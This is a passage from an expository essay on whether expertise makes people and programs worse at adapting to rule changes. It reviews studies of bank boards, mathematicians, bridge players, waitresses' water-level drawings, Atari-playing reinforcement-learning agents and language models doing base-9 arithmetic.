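Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied how organisations and fields that depend on specialists fare when conditions change. In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik followed 1,307 local US banks from 1996 to 2012. They recorded what proportion of each bank's directors had worked mainly in banking and whether the bank failed.

Across all the banks, the proportion of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with survival. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail. The researchers looked for uncertainty in banks that were growing quickly, lending in unusual markets or facing intense local competition (*Experts on corporate boards*, LSE Business Review, 2016).

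They also separated the effect of having many bankers on the board from that of having too few professions. A board with five bankers, three lawyers and two doctors is as diverse as one with two bankers, five lawyers and three doctors, but it has more bankers. The link between bankers and bank failure remained after they accounted for diversity and for some kinds of bank being more likely to appoint bankers.

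Cognitive entrenchment is one of three causes that Almandoz and Tilcsik propose. They inferred it from earlier research and from interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants, some of whom described the "baggage" that bankers bring from earlier jobs. They didn't measure how stable any director's schemas were.

The other two proposed causes are overconfidence and a lack of disagreement. One chief executive said that a board full of bankers tends to "reach for loans a little bit more". According to IESE Business School's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), directors from other professions may want a fuller explanation before they approve a risky loan, but tend not to challenge colleagues with long careers in banking. Experts may also hide gaps in their knowledge because everyone expects them to know the answer. A board could therefore make a bad decision even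 if a good objection would have changed every banker's mind.

Under Dane's first moderator, change should keep experts flexible, but the effect depends on when the change happens. A banker who spent thirty years in a quiet market and then joined the board of a fast-growing bank would bring a schema that those quiet years had made stable. One who had worked through several booms and crashes should do better. The moderator therefore doesn't necessarily predict the opposite result when a bank is growing rapidly or its market is unpredictable. To test it, the researchers would need to compare boards whose bankers had these different histories, because the proportion of bankers on a board doesn't distinguish between them.

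### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

In one large study, specialists did better when their field began to change quickly. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, studied mathematicians outside the Soviet Union after its collapse, which they date to 1989. The Soviet government had kept much of its mathematicians' work from reaching other countries. When that work became available, it added much new knowledge to fields in which Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, and much less to others.

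Teodoridis and colleagues compared 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians using their publications from 1980 to 2000. They classed mathematicians as specialists if all their work before the Soviet collapse fell within one of 33 subfields, and as generalists if they were among the tenth whose work was spread most widely. The least varied generalists had about as much variety as someone who divides their papers equally between two subfields. The researchers measured output as the number of papers plus the number of later citations to them.

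In the slower fields, specialists' output after the collapse fell by about 22 per cent relative to generalists'. In the fields that sped up, the change in specialists' relative output was about 83 per cent better than that. Since these percentages are ratios, we multiply them to find the overall change in the fast fields:

0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43.

Specialists' output there rose by about 43 per cent relative to generalists'. The gap opened only after the Soviet collapse. The main results also held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition with new arrivals for jobs probably doesn't explain them.

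These results fit Dane's first moderator, because specialists did relatively well where the environment was changing and relatively badly where it wasn't. They only partly support the second, because working in several subfields seems to have helped in slower fields but may have left generalists in faster fields with too little time to keep up.

However, the researchers didn't measure schemas, and their results have other possible explanations. Specialists in a slow field may run out of good problems, however flexible they are. In a fast field, specialists may produce more partly because more people want to work with them. Their number of collaborators in the faster fields rose by as much as 46 per cent relative to generalists', compared with the change in the slower fields.

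The change was also easier on specialists than a deep rule change would have been. A newly available Soviet theorem could give a specialist in Fourier analysis a better method or make her current project redundant, but it didn't make her existing theorems false. Specialists had to learn a lot of new mathematics but discard little of what they knew, so the study is better evidence that experts can add to a schema than that they can revise one.

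## Do the studies show that expertise itself causes the harm?

The Soviet mathematics made little existing knowledge false, so the claim that expertise itself causes harm still depends mainly on the bridge and tax studies. Critics can explain much of that evidence without assuming that expertise did any harm.

### Were the bridge players still experts?

Bilalić and colleagues argue that changing the rules of a game creates a new game. Altered bridge resembles ordinary bridge, but the bridge experts had never practised it, so they weren't experts in it. On this view, their performance dropped more than the novices' only because skill in one game carries over imperfectly to another, not because experts are inflexible.

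A possible reply draws on Kilov's comparison of expertise to brittle software, which seems reliable but fails badly when something in its environment changes slightly. If a small change to bridge spoils a player's skill, her skill is brittle, whatever we call the altered game.

The reply works only if the altered game still belongs to the same domain, which Kilov's definitions don't settle. He defines a domain as roughly the set of situations people can reach by following the rules. Taken literally, this definition supports Bilalić and colleagues, because a new rule about the lead changes which situations can arise. Kilov also accepts that people can stop being experts, with no change in their abilities, if the rules change enough. But he adds that not every new rule creates a new domain, since the rules of chess have changed over time, and he doesn't say how much change would create one.

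It is hard to find a test for when a rule change creates a new game. Counting the changed words in the rulebook won't work, because replacing "highest" with "lowest" can overturn a player's whole strategy. Judging by how much the experts suffer is circular, since one side could then call any change that hurts experts a new game. Without a better test, calling expertise brittle mostly restates the disagreement about whether the players were still experts.

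We don't need to settle that to ask whether years of ordinary bridge made people worse at the altered game, which is called negative transfer. The question also matters in practice. If a government changes how businesses deduct repairs, tax advisers have to keep giving advice, and a client needs to know whether an experienced adviser is still the better choice, even if tax now counts as a new game.

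The bridge experts still outplayed the novices after the rules changed. We would expect experts to play like novices in a wholly new game, so some of their expertise must still have applied. But if it helped them on balance, the study doesn't show that they would have played better without it.

Brittle skill may also stop helping without doing harm. Kilov describes a 2002 study by Sims and Mayer in which highly skilled players of Tetris, a video game about fitting shapes together, were better than less skilled players at mentally rotating Tetris shapes but not at rotating other shapes, letters or numbers. Kilov takes the experimental results seriously but says he is agnostic about what explains them.

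### Experts have further to fall

Suppose that guessing earns 40 points out of 100 on a test, and that a rule change has these effects:

| Group | Before | After | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of margin above 40 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% | 60% |
| Novices | 50 | 44 | 6 | 12% | 60% |

The experts lost five times as many points as the novices and a larger share of their total score. But anyone could earn 40 points by guessing. The experts' margin above guessing fell from 50 points to 20, and the novices' fell from 10 to 4, so each group lost 60 per cent of its margin. The change could have made the same proportion of everyone's knowledge useless, without harming experts in particular.

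This happens whatever the size of the change. Write c for the chance score, E₀ and N₀ for the experts' and novices' scores before the change, and k for the fraction of its margin that each group loses. Then the experts lose k(E₀ − c) points and the novices lose k(N₀ − c). The experts' loss is larger whenever they started ahead. After the change, the experts' lead is

(1 − k)(E₀ − N₀),

which can shrink to nothing but can't become negative. A proportional loss can therefore explain any larger drop but never a crossover.

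Bridge probably has a chance score of this kind, because a player who picks legal cards at random still wins some tricks if she holds enough aces. Sternberg's summaries give no scores, so we can't use them to compare the experts' and novices' margins.

A score below chance would be more informative. Losing all their useful knowledge would only have brought the experts down to 40, the score expected from guessing. A drop to 30 would therefore have shown that something they knew was leading them to wrong answers.

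In the bridge study, the surface changes provide the best evidence against the idea that experts lost more points only because they had more to lose. If that were the only reason, experts should also have lost more than novices after a surface change, though the amounts would be smaller. Bilalić and colleagues report that novices lost more in that case. The kind of change therefore seems to matter, but this doesn't show that old knowledge misled the experts. A deep change could make the experts' extra knowledge useless without misleading them.

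This objection applies less to the tax study. Without aids, the practitioners transferred the ruling no better than the students did, so their performance had no more room to drop than the students' did.

### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

In a 1998 article, Wiley used word puzzles to test whether knowing a lot about baseball could mislead people. Each puzzle gives three words, and the solver has to find a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. The answer for *blue*, *knife* and *cottage* is *cheese*.

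Some of the puzzles were designed to mislead baseball fans. Given *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, a fan may think of *home*, since home plate is where the batter stands and "broken home" is a familiar phrase. But *home* doesn't go with *shot*, and the correct answer is *glass*.

Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, an earlier conference paper, reports results for 24 psychology students. She gave them a baseball quiz with 45 questions and divided them into twelve who scored at least 15 and twelve who scored less. They solved these proportions of the puzzles:

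| Type of puzzle | Less baseball knowledge | More baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No connection with baseball | 50% | 50% |
| Baseball suggests the right answer | 40% | 38% |
| Baseball suggests a wrong answer | 40% | 15% |

The two groups did equally well on the puzzles unrelated to baseball. This suggests that the students who knew more about baseball started with no advantage that they could lose, and that they were probably no worse at word puzzles in general. They gave baseball-related wrong answers on 31 per cent of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11 per cent for the other students. That difference wasn't quite statistically significant, but it is in the direction we would expect if their knowledge caused the errors.

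The experiment was small. Each student saw only five misleading puzzles, so the gap between 40 and 15 per cent is little more than one puzzle per person. Oddly, knowing more about baseball didn't help when baseball suggested the right answer.

Bilalić and colleagues object that people who know baseball aren't experts at word puzzles, least of all at ones designed to mislead them. Some of Wiley's students weren't experts on baseball either, since they could join the more knowledgeable group by answering a third of the quiz correctly. Her results are good evidence that familiar knowledge can mislead people, but she didn't change any rules or test people on a skill they usually practise.

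### Waitresses, bartenders and tilted glasses

When someone tilts a glass of water and holds it still, the surface stays level with the ground, but many adults draw it incorrectly. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) reported that people who serve drinks for a living do worse than others at this drawing task. Wiley (1998) cites their study, alongside the bridge and tax studies, as a case of novices outperforming experts.

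In Munich, 120 people drew the water's surface on a picture of a tilted glass. They were in six groups of 20: waitresses who worked at Oktoberfest, bartenders, housewives, bus drivers, male students and female students. A line within five degrees of horizontal counted as correct. The waitresses and bartenders were correct 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for the housewives and bus drivers. Waitresses with more years in the job tended to make larger errors.

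Hecht and Proffitt suggest that people who carry full glasses learn to avoid spills by watching the liquid's position relative to the rim. They then judge the surface in the drawing against the glass instead of the ground, and so draw it tilted. Some of the waitresses and bartenders didn't believe the right answer until the experimenter showed them with real water.

The 20-point difference is less impressive when we separate the groups. The bus drivers got 15 right and the bartenders 8, while the housewives got 6 and the waitresses 5, so nearly all of the difference came from comparing two groups of 20 men.

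Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1997) found the opposite in North America. Bartenders, waiters and waitresses were more accurate on two versions of the task than salespeople and clerical workers of equivalent gender, age and education. The tighter matching is a reason to prefer this study, but it also had only 20 people in each group, so either result could have been due to chance.

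In *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) returned to Oktoberfest with a much larger sample. They published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, and a member of the original team helped them recreate the materials. They recruited 407 people and analyzed 370, excluding those who hadn't drawn a line and those in the comparison group who had served drinks.

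This time, the average error was 9.2 degrees for people who served drinks and 9.5 degrees for the others. The standardised gap, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It was 0.67 in the original study, with servers doing worse, and −0.02 in the replication, which is practically zero. With their sample, Tenney and colleagues had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

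They also considered whether the effect might be real but smaller than first reported. Hecht and Proffitt's study would have had only a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, and the effect in the replication was reliably smaller than that. The original study was therefore too small to provide good evidence for any effect consistent with the replication.

Students made up 153 of the 170 people in the comparison group. This is a weakness, but students had done well in 1995, so comparing servers mainly with them should have made it easier to find that servers do worse. Restricting the servers to those with at least five years' experience didn't meaningfully change the results. Tenney and colleagues conclude that there is probably no meaningful difference between the groups. They also observed that servers at the festival seemed more concerned with delivering the heavy mugs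 quickly than with avoiding spills, which casts doubt on the original explanation.

Many writers have cited the 1995 result without the contrary one from 1997. Tenney and colleagues name Dane's article on cognitive entrenchment as an example. His theory doesn't depend on the finding about waitresses, but the evidence that prompted it was weaker than it appeared.

### Experience, skill and age

Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert, and in accounting the difference can be large. Davis and Solomon (1989), in *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting*, argue that experience is a questionable stand-in for expertise because accountants often don't find out whether their judgments were right. For example, an auditor may have to judge how reliable a company's internal controls are, but there is no correct value to check her answer against. Davis and Solomon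 think many of the inconsistent results in accounting research probably come from using experience in place of expertise.

In the tax study, the poor results came from the more experienced practitioners. If repeating a habit can strengthen it even when nobody corrects it, those practitioners may have become quick and confident without becoming more accurate. The study would then show that long repetition can interfere with applying a new ruling, but not that expertise can.

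The bridge study gives stronger evidence that expertise causes the harm, since its experts played better than the novices under the usual rules. But the two groups may differ in ways other than skill. People who have played bridge for decades are likely to be older than beginners, and age might make it harder to learn any new rule. The experts may also care more about the real game and put less effort into a strange version.

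The results after surface changes are some evidence against motivation as the explanation, but not against age. If experts did badly because they didn't take altered games seriously, they should also have done badly when the suits had new names. But if age made them slower to learn new rules, they might still have had no trouble with renamed suits, which involve no new rule. Researchers could control for age by recruiting beginners as old as the experts. In the water-level research, the study with closer matching reversed the original result, although chance may also have contributed to the reversal.

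### Have other researchers repeated the central studies?

The bridge and tax results date from 1989 and 1991. In 2008, Bilalić and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether experts are flexible and called it "sparse and unconvincing" on both sides. They mentioned the replication that contradicted the water-level study, but no replication of the bridge experiment. In 2021, Kilov still relied on the original researchers' publications for both the bridge and tax results.

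Someone may have repeated either experiment, but until we find an independent replication, we shouldn't treat the bridge experts' larger drop as an established fact about experts in general. The tax result has somewhat more support because it appeared in two experiments. The same team's 1993 studies addressed different questions, so they don't count as a further replication.

The history of the water-level task shows that a striking result can have a plausible explanation, appear in a good journal, be cited for thirty years, and then fail a careful test. It doesn't show that the bridge and tax results are wrong.

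### An experiment that would answer the objections

The most direct test would train new experts rather than recruit existing ones. Researchers could randomly assign people who have never played a particular card game to different amounts of practice. The groups would then start out similar in age, motivation and everything else, apart from chance differences.

The game could be a simple one in which the winner of each trick leads to the next. One group would play it for 40 hours and another for four. A third group would learn only the new rule, under which whoever played the lowest card leads. All three would then spend the same time on the new rule and play the same deals. The third group's results would show how well people do without the old habit. Luchins had a similar comparison group in his water-jar research, but his other participants had practised for only a few minutes.

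The 40-hour group would also have more general skill at cards, such as remembering what other people have played, and this could hide the damage from an old habit. A fourth group could practise for 40 hours with a lead rule that varied from deal to deal, with the experimenter announcing it each time. These players would gain the same general experience without relying on one rule. If they did better under the new rule than the original 40-hour group, practising a single rule would be the likely cause of the difference.

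The researchers could change the rule to a different degree for each group of players. One group would play with only the suits renamed. In a second group, the lowest card would decide who leads next only when a club was led. In a third, it would do so when a club or a diamond was led, and in a fourth, when any suit was led. The results would show whether the experts' losses grow steadily as more of their old plays become wrong, without anyone having to decide what counts as a new game.

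To address the problem of scale, researchers could use a computer to calculate how many tricks random play and perfect play would win on each deal, and score these as 0 and 100. They would also record how often each person played the card that the old rule favoured when the new rule made it a mistake.

The comparison between the group with 40 hours under the old rule and the group that learned only the new rule has three possible results:

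| Result under the new rule | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The practised group does better | The old practice helps overall, even if the group's score has dropped a long way |
| The groups do equally well | The old practice has no overall effect, or its benefits and harms cancel out |
| The practised group does worse | The old practice harms performance overall |

If the third result were also stronger after 40 hours of practice than after four, we would have good evidence that the harm grows with practice. The researchers should also test people repeatedly to measure recovery.

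Such an experiment would take a lot of playing time. Tenney and colleagues had 370 people in two groups, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.29. With groups of that size, the roughly 185 people in one group would each have to play for 40 hours, or 7,400 hours in total. Forty hours is still far less practice than a tournament bridge player has had. The researchers could also give the same altered deals to experienced card players and check whether they make the same old-rule errors more often than people who practised for 40 hours.

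## Do game-playing programs fail when the rules of the game change?

Testing whether practice itself makes card players worse at adapting to changed rules would take thousands of hours of play. The experiment is much easier with a computer program, because researchers can train it from scratch, save a copy at each stage, and then change the game. Several teams have done something like this with old Atari video games. Their programs often did very badly after changes that people handled easily. But the programs also failed after surface changes, which had little effect on the bridge experts, and there is only limited evidence that longer training makes the failures worse.

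### How a program can learn the wrong cue

Most of these programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program receives the image on the screen, chooses an action such as moving left, and receives a reward when its score rises. At first it acts roughly at random. Training then adjusts the numbers in its neural network to make actions that tended to lead to points more likely. The resulting policy links what is on the screen to an action. Nobody gives the program the rules, so training favours any behaviour that earns points in that version of the game, even behaviour that works only because some feature of the game never changes.

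In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its paddle stays at roughly the height of the ball. A program can therefore play well by following either one. Suppose the ball is at height b, the opponent's paddle is at height p, and the policy moves its own paddle to

(1 − w)b + wp,

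where w is how much the policy relies on the opponent's paddle. If p always equals b, the answer is b whatever the value of w, so the score gives training no reason to prefer one value to another. But if the opponent stops moving, the policy misses the ball by w(b − p). With w = 0.9, the ball at 80 and the opponent stuck at 20, it moves to 26 and misses by 54.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, tested game-playing programs with software that changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A program trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, won the ordinary game by an average of 16 points but lost the altered one by 12.6.

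A larger test by much of the same team had similar results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) compared programs trained by six methods. After a change to Pong, programs trained by five of the methods went from winning by 5 to 20 points to losing by 13 to 18. Those trained by the sixth, IMPALA, still won, but by 6 points instead of 9.

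An opponent that stands still hardly changes the game for a person who watches the ball, but it makes a previously good strategy wrong for a policy that follows the opponent's paddle. Whether the change is deep therefore depends on how the player was doing the task, as with the relabelled keyboard. Inspecting the program beforehand may not reveal how it plays. Maps of which parts of the screen influence its choices highlight the ball and both paddles, but they don't show how the program uses each one.

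### Changing only the colours

Recolouring a game is a surface change for most people, but it can ruin a program's performance. When Blüml and colleagues turned the player's boxer red in Boxing, all six programs' scores fell from 77 or more to just below zero. In River Raid, a jet-flying game, changing the colours cut the PPO program's score from 16,186 to 368.

Some colour changes had little effect. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The PPO program normally scored 391. It scored 413 with all the bricks turned red, but only 4 with the paddle and ball turned red. The program apparently relied on the usual colours of the paddle and ball, but not on those of the bricks.

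These failures may have more to do with vision than strategy. If a program can no longer find its own boxer on the screen, we can learn little from its score about how well it can box. Blüml and colleagues also tested programs that receive information about the game's objects, such as their positions, instead of the raw image. Colour changes had very little effect on these programs, but most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in performance. This is closer to the pattern among the bridge experts.

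### Changing how the game works

The table shows some of the average scores that Delfosse and colleagues reported. The first two columns are for a PPO program trained on the ordinary game, and the third is for one trained only on the altered game. The human players had practised only the ordinary game.

| Game and alteration | Program, ordinary game | Same program, altered game | Program trained on altered game | People, ordinary game | People, altered game | Random play, altered game |
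|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Freeway: all cars move at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |
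| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |

The program's score fell in every game, but it didn't always end up behind the human players. It stayed well ahead in Boxing and finished about level with them in Pong. Freeway and Space Invaders showed a crossover, with the program starting ahead and finishing behind. But each human average may come from as few as three people, and their scores in Space Invaders varied widely, so the crossover in that game could easily be due to chance.

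In the first five games, a program trained on the altered version played that version far better than one trained on the ordinary version. The method could therefore learn the altered games, but the policy it had learned on the ordinary ones didn't suit them.

In Kangaroo, players score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Without enemies, people could walk safely to the baby, and their scores rose. The program trained on the ordinary game scored zero in this version, but so did the one trained without enemies, so habits from the ordinary game can't explain the failure. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the program had never learned to reach the end because it hadn't received a reward for doing so.

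A large drop doesn't show negative transfer either. In every altered game in the table except Kangaroo, the program trained on the ordinary game did better than random play. An untrained program would play roughly at random, so the old training still helped on balance.

An earlier experiment came closer to showing harm. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used alternative versions of games that the original makers had built in for human players. A program trained on ordinary Freeway with DQN, an older reinforcement learning method, scored 31.4 on that version but only 0.2 on one with more traffic, faster vehicles and some buses. Repeating the single most successful action would have scored about 5. This comparison is slightly unfair because the best action was chosen in hindsight, but a program that does worse than holding the joystick in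 one direction is probably doing something counterproductive.

### People adapted, but they weren't experts

Blüml and colleagues also ran a much larger human study, with about 130 people and 15 games. Each person practised one ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars now chased the player constantly, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed.

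To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers measured how much of a player's advantage over random play remained. If M₀ and M₁ are the player's scores before and after the alteration, and R₀ and R₁ are the scores from random play, the change is

[(M₁ − R₁) − (M₀ − R₀)] / (M₀ − R₀).

This measure addresses the objection that experts can lose more because they start from a higher level. Even by this measure, IMPALA, which generally coped better than the other five methods, lost more than half of its margin in 10 of the 15 games.

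Two features of the study make the contrast between people and programs less clear. The researchers chose games in which they expected people to do as well or better after the change and in which most programs had already done worse, so we can't use the 15 games to estimate how often programs fail in general. People also always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, which should have raised their scores, although the researchers think tiredness may have lowered them in Ms. Pac-Man.

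A more basic problem is that the people were close to novices, while the programs had trained on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play at the console's normal 60 frames a second. The people had also spent years learning how moving objects behave outside the game. The study therefore can't separate the effect of long practice from the many other differences between a person and a program. A fairer comparison would include people who had played each game for hundreds of hours.

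Some programs did better when a game became simpler, and others did worse. In StarGunner, where players shoot down flying enemies, Blüml and colleagues made the enemies stay still. IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. All three had trained on the ordinary version of the game, so the training method, and perhaps luck, affected whether what a program had learned still worked.

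### Does longer training make the drop worse?

Two studies from 2018 each compared a program late in training with the same program earlier on, which is the best parallel to comparing human experts with novices.

Farebrother and colleagues trained a DQN program on ordinary Freeway, saved a copy every 500,000 frames, and tested each copy on three altered versions of the game. In two of them, both with heavier and faster traffic, scores rose at first and then fell as training went on, so less-trained copies did better than more-trained ones. People claim a similar crossover for human experts. In the third version, where some cars sped up and slowed down, scores levelled off instead of falling. The researchers didn't see a clear rise and fall in the other three games they tested.

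They describe the decline as overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Early in training, a Freeway program may learn something useful in any traffic, such as moving up the screen. Later, it may improve by learning exactly how the cars move in the ordinary version.

If this explanation is right, discouraging overfitting should help. The researchers retrained the program with two standard techniques for this. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely on just a few of them, and the other technique penalises large numbers in the network. With both, the final score in the version with buses rose from 0.2 to 5.8, and scores in that version now increased through most of training. However, the score on the ordinary game fell from 31.4 to 25.9. The techniques also made little or no difference in several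 other altered games, so overfitting of this kind is probably only part of the problem.

The second study, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), used Amidar, a game in which the player traces the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. The researchers compared a program fully trained over about 50 million actions with copies saved at 10, 20, 30 and 40 million. The less-trained copies coped slightly better with altered games, but the researchers call the difference minimal.

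Most of the alterations didn't change the rules. They moved the player's starting position, for example, or filled in part of the grid in advance. In one case, filling in a single line cut the fully trained program's reward to about a tenth, even though the change had brought it closer to finishing the level. After some alterations, the program mostly stayed where it was. These results show how closely a program can fit the situations it was trained on, but they are weak evidence about deep rule changes.

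The two HackAtari studies allow another rough comparison. The 2024 PPO program trained on 10 million frames, and its score fell from 2,312 to 456 when the Ms. Pac-Man maze changed, a loss of 80 per cent. The 2025 program trained on 200 million frames, and its score fell from 7,225 to between 326 and 357 in three other mazes, a loss of about 95 per cent. We would expect this if longer training increased the drop. But the mazes and other details may have differed between the studies, and the 2024 program's score in the changed maze was very uncertain, so the 2025 program's lower final score may not be a result of its longer training.

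### Is it better to retrain the program or start again?

Most of these tests stop the program from learning once the game changes, so they measure only the initial drop in performance. The bridge experts could keep learning, and they recovered. To study recovery in programs, Farebrother and colleagues trained their DQN programs on 50 million frames of the ordinary games, then on another 50 million frames of the altered ones. They compared these programs with new ones trained only on the altered games for 50 million frames.

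| Altered game | Old program, no retraining | Old program, retrained | Old program trained to avoid overfitting, then retrained | New program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Breakout: invisible bricks | 43.4 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 258.9 | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 753.6 |
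| Hero: start at level 5 | 82.1 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero: start at a later level | 33.9 | 92.5 | 211.0 | 326.1 |

The ordinary old program ended up ahead of the new one in seven of the experiment's nine altered games, though the difference in Breakout was negligible. A bad start under new rules therefore doesn't mean that the old training is worthless. In Freeway, the old program scored almost nothing at first but ended up far ahead of one that had never played the ordinary game. The researchers suspect that this happened because a new program seldom scores in heavy traffic, while the old one already tends to move upwards and so reaches the other side more often.

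Although the new programs had only half as much training in total, they beat the retrained old programs in five of the nine games after 100 million frames on the altered game. Whether to start again can therefore depend on whether an old program already exists. Retraining an existing program will often be quicker, but if there isn't one, there may be little reason to train on the original game first.

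In Hero, a game about rescuing miners from a series of mazes, the old training seems to have got in the way, an effect called negative transfer. The old program had practised from level 1. When it had to start at the later level, it scored only 92.5 after 50 million frames of retraining, compared with 326.1 for a new program. It was also behind after 10 million frames, with 74.4 against 116.3. Shiffrin and Schneider found something similar in people, who took longer to relearn a letter task after it was reversed than they had taken to learn the original.

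A neural network processes an image in layers, and the last layers turn the results into a value for each action. In another version of the Hero test, the researchers kept only the early layers of a program trained to avoid overfitting and replaced the rest with untrained ones. The program scored 455.2 at the later level, compared with 211 when they kept and retrained the whole network. So the original program may have learned to process the image usefully but to choose the wrong actions. In most of the other games, though, keeping the whole network worked better, and scores in Hero varied a lot between the five runs.

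### Does more varied training help?

Hatano and Inagaki expected people who practise in varied situations to become more adaptable. Witty and colleagues tested a similar idea by making their Amidar program take 50 random actions at the start of each training game, so that it had to continue from many different positions. This nearly doubled its reward in the altered games. It also did better than the standard program in every condition, including the ordinary game.

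Training from random starts helped less reliably when the researchers changed a rule. In a separate test, they changed how the enemies moved, kept the layers that process the image fixed, and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps. Programs that had trained from random starts didn't consistently do better. Their training had varied the positions but not how the enemies moved. Preparing a program for enemies that move differently may require varying the enemies' movement during training.

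Another approach is to have the program learn how the game works and use that knowledge to plan its actions. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) built a program that learns small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick. They compared it with a program trained by A3C, then a standard method, which learns a policy directly. Both programs learned ordinary Breakout and then played versions with a different layout.

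When the researchers moved the paddle in Breakout up by a few pixels, the rule-learning program averaged 41.4 points, slightly more than its 36.3 on the standard game. The A3C program averaged 0.6, or 11.1 when it also received information about the objects. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the rule-learning program scored 35.2 and the A3C program less than 10. The researchers didn't report how well the A3C program played the standard game, so we can't tell how much its score fell. They say that people have no trouble with such variations, but they didn't test people on them.

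The rule-learning program had an advantage in this test because the layout changed while the causes and effects stayed the same. If the ball had started passing through bricks, the program's learned rules would have been wrong too. It might still have recovered faster, since it could replace the rule about bricks and keep the ones about walls and the paddle. Kansky and colleagues didn't test this, so their results show that learned rules can still work in a new layout, but not how well a program adapts when a rule of the game changes.

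## Do stronger language models cling more to familiar rules?

A program trained on Breakout can discover a rule change only by playing, but a language model can be told about it in advance. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous amounts of writing, and most are then trained further to follow instructions. Researchers can therefore state a changed rule in the prompt, the text they give the model, and compare its answers with those it gives under the usual rule. Participants in the tax study likewise read a ruling before they tackled the problem.

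If skill with the usual rule makes a changed one harder to follow, stronger models should lose more points than weaker ones when the rule changes. "Stronger" can mean scoring higher under the usual rule, or having more training and more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stronger models have often lost more points. Under the changed rule, they have still scored at least as well as weaker models in most tests, but they have scored worse in some.

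### Adding in base 9

Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 27 + 35, the ones column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. Someone who added in base 10 from habit would answer 62.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models, including GPT-4 (then OpenAI's strongest), on 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of several bases. They also changed the rules of ten other tasks. For each task, they asked an easier question to check whether the model had understood the new rule. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after 28, and the right answer was 30.

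These are the percentages of correct answers on four of the tasks, before and after the change, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Task and change | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: base 9 instead of base 10 | 98 → 39 | 99 → 10 | 99 → 1 | 82 → 1 |
| Working out what a program does: lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74 → 25 | 54 → 11 | 36 → 6 | No score given |
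| Placing objects on a map: directions turned by 180 degrees | 98 → 9 | 82 → 29 | 85 → 49 | 84 → 91 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal: knights and bishops swapped | 88 → 54 | 60 → 49 | 60 → 50 | 49 → 51 |

Whether GPT-4, the best model, lost the most depends on the measure. On the programming task, it lost the most points (49, against 43 for GPT-3.5 and 30 for Claude) but the smallest share of its original score (66 per cent, against 80 and 83). In chess, half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50. GPT-4 had the biggest lead over guessing and lost nearly all of it, while the other models had little lead to lose.

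In the map task, GPT-4 scored 14 points higher than PaLM-2 on the unaltered map but lower on all six altered maps that Wu and colleagues tried. GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly every time in the comprehension check, but it usually failed to use them when placing objects.

Still, this may have little to do with GPT-4 being stronger. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models were familiar with different conditions because they had trained on different data. Some plotting software puts the vertical axis upside down, for example, and PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped than on the normal map. The crossover also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, PaLM-2 was already ahead on the normal map, by 90 to 79.

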